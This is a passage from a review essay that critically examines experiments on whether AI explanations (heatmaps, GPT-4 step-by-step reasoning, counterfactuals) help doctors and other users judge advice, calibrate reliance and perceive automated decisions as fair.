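Chanda and colleagues (2025) report a standardised effect of 0.29, which needs care when compared with other studies because it is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. Hedges' g divides by the spread of scores instead. That spread was about 11.5 points, so the same gain gives a g of about 0.24.

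The experiments also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) gained slightly more from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2 (p = 0.03). In the 2025 study, gains were unrelated to years of experience (a correlation of −0.08). The two studies measured experience differently, and the first correlation was weak.

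### Heatmaps for neurosurgeons

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Each surgeon read 25 MRI scans, both without help and with an AI that was 88.0% accurate. The AI's explanation was a heatmap.

The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report that the prediction improved accuracy significantly and that adding the heatmap brought no significant further improvement. The surgeons made 875 readings in each condition (35 × 25), so the 0.8-point difference between the two aided conditions is about 7 readings.

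With the prediction alone, the surgeons already performed as well as the AI. To do better, they would have had to recognise its mistakes, and the heatmap did not reliably help them do that. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the explanation were for the worse. If the other 69% were corrections, a net gain of 7 readings implies that the explanation changed only about 18 of 875 decisions.

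This experiment also shows how a review can overstate the benefits of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on clinicians' decisions, and classified 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no impact and 1 as negative. They cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction and only 0.8 from the heatmap. The review included comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI, so its count of 23 does not show how often explanations improved on advice alone. Many of the studies were also small, with ten or fewer clinicians taking part in 33 of the 51 reviewed.

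Some other experiments in the review did separate the two. Natali and colleagues gave 16 orthopaedists colour-coded heatmaps on top of AI predictions and found no improvement in accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, and the added detail lowered their accuracy compared with the simplest version.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude in their review that explanations based on similar cases or named medical concepts look more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence on accuracy is thin. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, showing 16 clinicians similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The 118 participants in the strongest experiment the review cites for this kind of explanation, by Mertes and colleagues, were not medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

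### Whether explanations protect doctors from wrong advice

An explanation that did not improve average accuracy could still be useful if it stopped doctors from following dangerous advice. In the largest relevant experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists make 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps combined with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result cannot be due to an algorithm failing to produce sensible heatmaps.

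Nagendran and colleagues, also cited in the review, tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Chanda and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists made more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on an image when they rejected the AI's diagnosis than when they accepted it, whether or not the AI explained it. With explanations, they made about 23 fixations per image when they rejected the diagnosis and 17 when they accepted it. Without explanations, they made about 20 and 14.

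### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The clearest reported gain among doctors comes from explanations written by a language model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

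The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and the marking was strict. In one case the answer was manganese poisoning, and "metabolic toxicity" did not count as correct. The task differs from the two-way choices in most other experiments because a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion still has to come up with the right diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 was unaided, and the other three saw advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand:

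| Group | Radiologists | What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Difference from unaided group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | one diagnosis, with little or no reasoning | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to +11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to +9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points (+5.3 to +19.2) |

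The standard output serves as the advice-only condition, although it sometimes gave a brief rationale. It averaged 63 words, and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040).

This design avoids the main weakness of the melanoma experiments. Each radiologist saw every case once, in random order, so practice cannot explain the difference between groups. But the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about two dozen people. The interval is 14 points wide and barely excludes zero. Also, 42 of the 156 people who consented did not finish. If long explanations drove away the less patient radiologists, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

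**A more accurate AI in one group.** The larger difficulty is that the advice itself was not the same. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its presentation. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it gave the standard output. The difference between the groups therefore has two possible sources:

7.2 points = benefit of reading the reasoning + benefit of more accurate advice

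One extra correct case could matter a good deal here. Suppose that the advice differed on that case alone. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so about 90% of them would get the case right with the better advice. With the worse advice, the proportion could be between zero and about 70%, since about 30% followed wrong advice and the rest may or may not have found the right answer. Accuracy on that case would therefore be 20 to 90 points higher with the better advice. Since it is one case in 20, overall accuracy would be 1 to 4.5 points higher.

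Subtracting even the smallest of these figures, 1 point, from the estimate and both ends of its interval leaves 6.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +13.2, which is no longer significant. Subtracting 4.5 points leaves a gain of under 3 points.

Spitzer and colleagues addressed the problem in two ways. First, they fitted a statistical model to all the answers, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the standard output (p = 0.016). This is some evidence that the reasoning itself helped, but the adjustment works only if the model accurately estimates how much correct advice helps. Correct advice helps much more on a case that most radiologists would get wrong than on one they would get right anyway. If the model uses a single average for both, the estimated benefit of the reasoning could still include some of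 the benefit of correct advice.

Second, they compared the groups only on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. On these cases, the difference between radiologists who saw the reasoning (94.0% accurate) and those who saw the standard output (89.6%) was no longer significant.

This result does not show that the reasoning had no effect. The reported percentages fit a set of eight cases, with 173 right answers out of 184 in one group and 172 out of 192 in the other. If the answers are treated as independent, the difference is 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to +10. That interval includes the original estimate of 7.2 points, and it could be wider after accounting for each radiologist having given several answers.

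The remaining cases were also fairly easy. Unaided radiologists got 77.6% of them right, and the standard output raised this to nearly 90%, which left only about 10 points for the reasoning to add. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the restriction removes cases where the AI's support made more difference. The restricted comparison removes the confounding (the mixing of two causes) but discards most of the data.

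Across all 20 cases, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were 9.7 percentage points less accurate than those who saw step-by-step reasoning. On the restricted cases, however, the list group was the most accurate, at 95.8%. The researchers suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others. But GPT-4's first choice in the list was right in only 65% of cases, and a worse first suggestion may account for much of the difference.

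Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to check GPT-4's conclusions and override its mistakes. Their data support this only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists given a list followed its first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those given step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. However, the figures for the standard output, which gave little more than a diagnosis, were 25.0% and 30.6%, so reading the reasoning did not make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice.

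Step-by-step reasoning also made little difference when both the diagnosis and the explanation were right. Radiologists followed such advice 90.8% of the time with the reasoning and 90.1% with the standard output. The formats differed clearly only when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists then followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the standard output. This helped their accuracy, but it suggests that a long argument can persuade people even when it is flawed. The cases behind these percentages differ between formats, so the comparison is rough.

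Other checks also suggest that the result is fragile. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was significant only at the 10% level. When they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. The second adjustment may go too far, since greater length is part of how the reasoning differs from the standard output.

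For the cases in this experiment and this early-2024 version of GPT-4, asking for step-by-step reasoning probably led to better diagnoses than asking for a bare answer. A hospital choosing between the two would not need to know whether the benefit came from better answers by the model or from radiologists reading its reasoning, but that distinction matters for any claim about the effect of explanations.

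The researchers could have settled this question by showing one group GPT-4's full reasoning and another group only the final diagnosis from that reasoning, so that both received equally accurate advice. The melanoma experiments avoided this problem because clinicians saw the same system's diagnoses with and without explanations. The GPT-4o experiment of Marusich and colleagues also avoided it, because every group saw the same predictions.

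### Evidence from routine practice

In all these experiments, doctors judged prepared cases without a patient in front of them, which could alter the results in either direction. Half the images in the melanoma experiments showed melanomas, but most moles that a dermatologist examines are harmless. Chanda and colleagues (2025) caution that their findings may not carry over to such conditions. Dermatologists in a clinic also know the patient's history, which the experiments left out.

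Two recent reviews describe no trial that compared explained with unexplained AI output in routine care. Ud Din and colleagues, who searched for studies up to November 2025, found no randomised controlled trials of explanations in clinical use. Only 4 of the 51 studies they reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable scanners, smartphone cameras and similar devices. Two gave users explanations, and none examined whether the explanations influenced decisions. Both reviews cover only medical imaging, so they could have missed a trial in another field.

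Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Carlile and colleagues that comes closest to a test in routine practice. A hospital emergency department gave 45 physicians an AI system that read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia and marked its findings with heatmaps. The AI was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnostic decisions.

Ud Din and colleagues treat this as evidence against heatmaps, but it is at least as much evidence that the advice went unused, because the predictions and heatmaps were shown together and the review mentions no group that received predictions alone. Another of the four studies, by Liu and colleagues, found that an AI with real-time explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three medical centres. The reported improvement also doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

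## Experiments on trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so the emergency physicians who left their diagnoses unchanged may still have thought highly of the AI that read their X-rays. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suspect that confusing the two has made the evidence on explanations look more contradictory than it is. They use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

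Lai and Tan tested heatmaps on fake hotel reviews and used the word "trust" for the share of AI predictions that people followed, which is a measure of reliance. Cheng and colleagues explained an algorithm's university admissions decisions and then measured trust with a questionnaire. The explanations made no difference to the scores. Because the two experiments measured different things, their conclusions would seem to disagree about trust if read alone.

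Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, the risks of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In the first melanoma experiment, explanations raised clinicians' stated trust in the AI, but their agreement with it rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

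### What clinicians report about their trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024). Five reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. The reviewers rated the risk of bias (how far flaws in a study could have distorted its result) as moderate or moderate to high in all ten.

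The five reported increases in trust are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who thought an AI's results were easier to understand were more inclined to trust it. This is a correlation, and physicians who already trust AI may find it easier to understand. Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. But people can't observe how much they would have trusted the same system without explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues could not clearly establish how many clinicians took part in a third study or how its researchers measured trust.

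The three null results are just as uneven. One study had only two physicians, and Rosenbacke and colleagues count it as inconclusive in their discussion. In another, Cabitza and colleagues used the confidence of 13 radiologists as a stand-in for trust. They found that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, which does not show whether explanations affect trust.

The most informative of the three studies is by Gaube and colleagues, who showed X-rays with and without annotations to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, and neither group became significantly more confident in its diagnoses (p = 0.20 and p = 0.28). The non-radiologists did make more accurate diagnoses with the annotations (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.12), but these two p-values don't show that the annotations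 helped one group more than the other.

Naiseh and colleagues observed and interviewed physicians and pharmacists who used AI for cancer prescriptions in two studies, with mixed results. Some skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In the second study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

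### How opposite effects cancel out

The beer reviews and the first melanoma experiment both suggested that following more advice of both kinds, right and wrong, can leave accuracy almost unchanged. With two options per case, an explanation changes accuracy as follows:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × change in acceptance of right advice) − (share of advice that is wrong × change in acceptance of wrong advice)

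In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, the AI was right on 80, and people without explanations accepted 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Suppose that explanations raise these shares to 85% and 60%. The number of correct decisions is:

advice only: 64 + 12 = 76

with explanations: 68 + 8 = 76

The explanations lead to four more correct decisions where the AI is right and four fewer where it is wrong. A researcher who compared only the totals would report a null result, even though the explanations had two real effects and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice shrank from 40 points to 25. A larger sample wouldn't reveal this in the totals, because the true average difference is zero.

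The cancellation also depends on the proportion of wrong predictions in the study. If people changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right on 90 of 100 cases, explanations would raise accuracy by 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 points. If it was right on 50, they would lower accuracy by 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points. Many experimenters choose this proportion themselves, so the average effect depends partly on their design.

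Studies should report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because the same overall rate of acceptance can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers people who follow two-thirds of the advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. With two options to choose from, they get every case right if they reject exactly the wrong advice. If they reject only right advice, they get a third right. Where there are more than two options, studies should also report how often people who reject wrong advice find the right answer.

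Jakubik and colleagues' data appear to show cancellation. In their pilot study, 121 people recruited online decided whether to lend money to each of 12 applicants. The AI's recommendation was right for eight and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw a feature attribution, which explains the recommendation using facts about the applicant. A third saw predicted outcomes, meaning the financial return the AI expected from each option.

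People who saw predicted outcomes accepted 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% in the advice-only group. They accepted 83.8% of the right ones, compared with about 80% (a figure that follows from the group's overall accuracy). Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so the expected change in accuracy is:

(2/3 × 4) − (1/3 × 9) = 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.3 points

Accuracy was 65.5% with predicted outcomes and 65.9% without. Jakubik and colleagues describe this as two compensating effects, but the pilot was too small to establish either. The difference in acceptance of wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.14), and with about 40 people per group, its confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +19 percentage points. Much of the extra reliance came when the predicted outcome was a loss. People then accepted 80.6% of recommendations, compared with 70.7% in the advice-only group.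 The researchers had expected this because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but the differences between the three groups were also not significant (p = 0.08).

### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reported separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers with several kinds of language-model explanation. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but familiar enough for them to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four of them right, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

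Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
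| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |

The last two groups were equally accurate for different reasons. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, while those who read arguments for and against accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

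Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast, because the full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers just as much as the arguments did. The arguments for and against stood out for the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are serious. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 65% with the arguments for and against.

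These differences are also imprecise. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if we treat the judgements as independent, the confidence interval for the 6.6-point gain over the answer alone runs from about −3 to +16 points.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, and people who read them were slightly less accurate than people who read the full reasoning.

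### House prices and predictions of a model's answers

Counterfactual explanations usually give a single set of changes. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (April 2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested a version that gives a range of values for each feature. They divided 236 people from Mechanical Turk into four groups. One group saw only the AI's advice, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation: a feature attribution, an ordinary single-point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Both kinds of counterfactual showed what would lower the AI's valuation of a house by 50,000.

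After 40 rounds of estimating prices and learning the true values, participants saw 30 more houses and chose whether they or the AI should value each one. Only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the advice-only group did (p < 0.01). In half of these rounds, the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. The difference disappeared in those rounds, and all four groups chose the AI most of the time.

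Röber and colleagues call this choice "demonstrated trust", but it measures an unusual kind of reliance. People chose before they saw the AI's valuation, so they were delegating the decision rather than accepting or rejecting advice. Their own valuations tended to be less accurate than the AI's, so more delegation probably helped on average. The design can't show whether the interval group got better at recognising when to delegate.

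The researchers also describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the other explanations, which goes beyond their evidence. In the first 20 rounds, where people saw the AI's valuation before giving their own, errors in the interval group were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than in the advice-only group (p < 0.05). The reductions were 0.12 for single-point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for feature attributions (p = 0.16). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Over the whole experiment, the researchers compared each of the three explained groups with the advice-only group on five outcomes, and 2 of these 15 comparisons were significant. Even if explanations had no effect, 15 comparisons would produce at least one significant result more often than not, though the delegation result is harder to attribute to chance because its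 p-value is lower.

People can also become more confident without getting much better at a task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a related yes-or-no question. The first might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

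Participants made 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without, so the 2-point gain amounts to 14 correct predictions, with an interval of roughly −3 to +7 points. Confidence rose much more, but everyone did the task without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to either change. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model's behaviour, but these figures are much stronger evidence that explanations make people feel better able to anticipate it.

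### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the largest experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses publicly before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results. Some people saw the weights (a "clear" model) and others saw only the prediction (a "black box"). The formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain differences between the groups.

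The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, they judged twelve more. As the researchers expected, people who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. The researchers also expected this group to follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's. With groups this large, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

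The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the clear models corrected these mistakes less than people who saw the black boxes. Transparency therefore had no detectable benefit on ordinary apartments and did harm on unusual ones. Averaging the results over all twelve apartments would have made the harm look smaller.

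Both findings held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. A third experiment asked people for an estimate before and after they saw the model's prediction, and measured the weight of advice, which is how far they moved towards that prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The weight of advice again did not differ meaningfully between the clear model with two features and the black box with eight. But people with clear models corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because making their own estimate first led them to notice the odd layouts.

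In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested this idea by pointing out the unusual apartments to some participants. The disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared in this group but reappeared among participants who weren't warned. The researchers conclude that the extra detail probably overloaded people and distracted them from the apartments.

### When checking an explanation is worth the effort

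In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) attribute many earlier null results to the effort of checking explanations. People can accept the AI's answer without thinking, or they can engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's explanation. In this account, they weigh the effort of engaging against the value of a right answer, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it takes noticeably less effort than solving the task. On the LSAT questions used by Bansal and colleagues, for example, reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as answering the question.

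The researchers tested the account with mazes in which people had to find which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

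In the first study, 340 people saw suggestions either with or without highlighted paths. Half solved easy and medium mazes, and the other half solved hard ones. The figures below are on the scale of the study's statistical model, and positive numbers mean explanations reduced overreliance. The intervals are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
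|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance on medium and hard mazes but have no effect on easy ones. They found a clear reduction only on hard mazes, where explanations also raised accuracy in an exploratory analysis. They count the easy-maze result as a confirmed prediction, but its interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. Even without explanations, overreliance was much lower on easy mazes than on medium ones, so explanations had less to reduce. To show that the benefit grows with difficulty, they would have to compare the effects directly, which takes a larger sample.

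The evidence on the effort of reading an explanation is stronger. In the second study, another 170 people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people with highlighted paths did, on both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than people with no explanation. The two formats described the same route, so the difference probably came from the effort of following it. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately instead of assigning people to the two formats at random.

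A third, exploratory study made the AI's mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But a real system would rarely have the information needed to mark its own errors this way.

The fourth study varied the reward for 114 people solving hard mazes. Overreliance was lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Highlighted paths also reduced overreliance, with an estimate of 2.5 (interval 1.7 to 3.4). This repeats the first study's main result with new participants and is the best evidence that that result was not due to chance.

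In the last study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The credits they were willing to give up measured how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work, as the account predicts.

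An experiment on fact-checking also suggests that people look for a convenient way to check an answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let participants open the documents behind an AI's verdict on a claim. In early test sessions, people asked to judge whether the claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a time limit. The 208 participants in the main experiment still overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

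The cost-benefit account is harder to test on past experiments, because nobody measured the effort involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, judging the reviews was too easy for explanations to help, and the explanations for the LSAT questions were too hard to understand. Both suggestions are plausible, but the account can fit almost any null result if researchers can decide after the fact that a task was too easy or an explanation too difficult.

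The mazes are also an unusually favourable case for explanations. A highlighted path is a complete solution, and anyone can verify it without knowing how the AI found it. A heatmap on a brain scan shows which areas influenced the AI's grade, but the surgeon still has to grade the tumour. Most of the null results concern explanations of this second kind, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their own results extend to them.

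## Experiments with people who receive AI decisions

When a computer rejects a loan application, the applicant has no part in the decision, so researchers can't measure the applicant's accuracy as they do with surgeons or radiologists. Instead, they ask what the applicant thinks of the decision and of whoever made it, and what the applicant intends to do next.

These experiments usually measure perceived fairness, which psychologists divide into four parts. Outcome fairness is whether the person deserved the result, and process fairness is whether the way of deciding was sound. Informational fairness is whether the reasons given were candid, thorough and suited to the person, and interpersonal treatment is whether the person was shown respect. People only partly distinguish between these. Binns and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between rating the process as fair and rating the outcome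 as deserved, but only 0.36 between understanding the process and thinking the outcome deserved. An explanation could therefore improve understanding considerably but have very little effect on whether people think the outcome was deserved.

Other studies measure acceptance (whether people would put up with such a system), trust in the deciding body, or intention to appeal. Few studies have examined intention to appeal. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) complains that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves and ignore the right to contest a decision.

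None of these outcomes has a correct value. If an explanation makes a wrongly rejected applicant feel fairly treated, the fairness score rises and the applicant may drop a good appeal. This resembles overreliance, but researchers can't detect it in most of these experiments because the refusals are invented, so they are neither right nor wrong.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The largest experiment found a clear benefit from explanations. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions: on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Half the participants read that the decision was fully automated, and the other half saw an official's signature. Within each half, one group read only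 the decision and four groups also read some kind of reason. Everyone rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Added to the decision | Daycare version, in short | Gain in fairness, automated | Gain in fairness, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic statement | the applicable regulations govern the allocation | +0.30 | +0.39 |
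| General rule | allocation depends on capacity at the centres you chose | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Rule and counterfactual | you could have had an offer if you had considered centres further away | +1.10 | +0.74 |
| Rule and cause | the centres you chose have no free place | +1.22 | +0.82 |

All eight gains are significant, and those for automated decisions have confidence intervals of about 0.17 points either side. The published standard errors imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the cause raised ratings by roughly 0.9 standard deviations and the placebic statement by about 0.2. The placebic statement, which gave no real reason, therefore produced about a quarter of the gain from a specific reason. Specific reasons also raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones. Without reasons, people rated automated decisions about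 0.6 points less fair than human decisions, and with a cause or counterfactual the gap shrank to about 0.2.

Even here, a narrower study could have produced a null result. On the university application, the general rule made no significant difference to the perceived fairness of automated decisions (p = 0.056) or human ones (p = 0.26), with over 400 people in each group. Across both kinds of decision, the rule raised perceived fairness less than the placebic statement did.

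The content of the specific reasons also matters. A parent who is told that the centres are full learns something that would justify the refusal whoever made it. Henning and Langenbach wrote simplified reasons that would suit both an official and a machine, and did not take them from a working AI system. A list of feature weights from a credit model might do much less to justify a refusal.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the interview went badly, with questions that felt too personal, and the applicant then received a rejection email. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot conducted the interview and chose who went through. Half the emails gave no reason. The others explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years' experience in the field,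 as well as senior management and industry experience. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale.

| | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome fairness | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Process fairness | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

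For the AI, all four differences are significant (p < 0.001), with effect sizes between about 0.3 and 0.5. For the human recruiter, the reason had no significant effect on outcome fairness (p = 0.36). The interval for this effect runs from about −0.06 to +0.16 points, which excludes a gain as large as the one for the AI.

Malin and colleagues predicted that a reason would help more when it came from a human. On outcome fairness and interpersonal treatment, it helped significantly more when it came from an AI. On the other two measures, the difference between AI and human in how much a reason helped was not significant. They count these two null results as support for their prediction, although both estimates were in the opposite direction.

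An older experiment found no benefit from explaining an automated decision. Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a human or an automated scheduler had denied their request for vacation. Participants received no explanation, one that appealed to equal treatment, or one that appealed to equity (broadly, giving people what they are due). Leaving out the explanation lowered perceived informational fairness only when a human had made the decision. Perhaps people expect reasons from a manager but not from scheduling software.

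The sample was small for such a conclusion. Each of the six conditions had about 35 people, so a comparison of explained with unexplained automated refusals has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed gains of the size that Malin and colleagues found for the AI. The two experiments also measured different kinds of fairness, so they don't directly contradict each other.

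### Trust in public bodies

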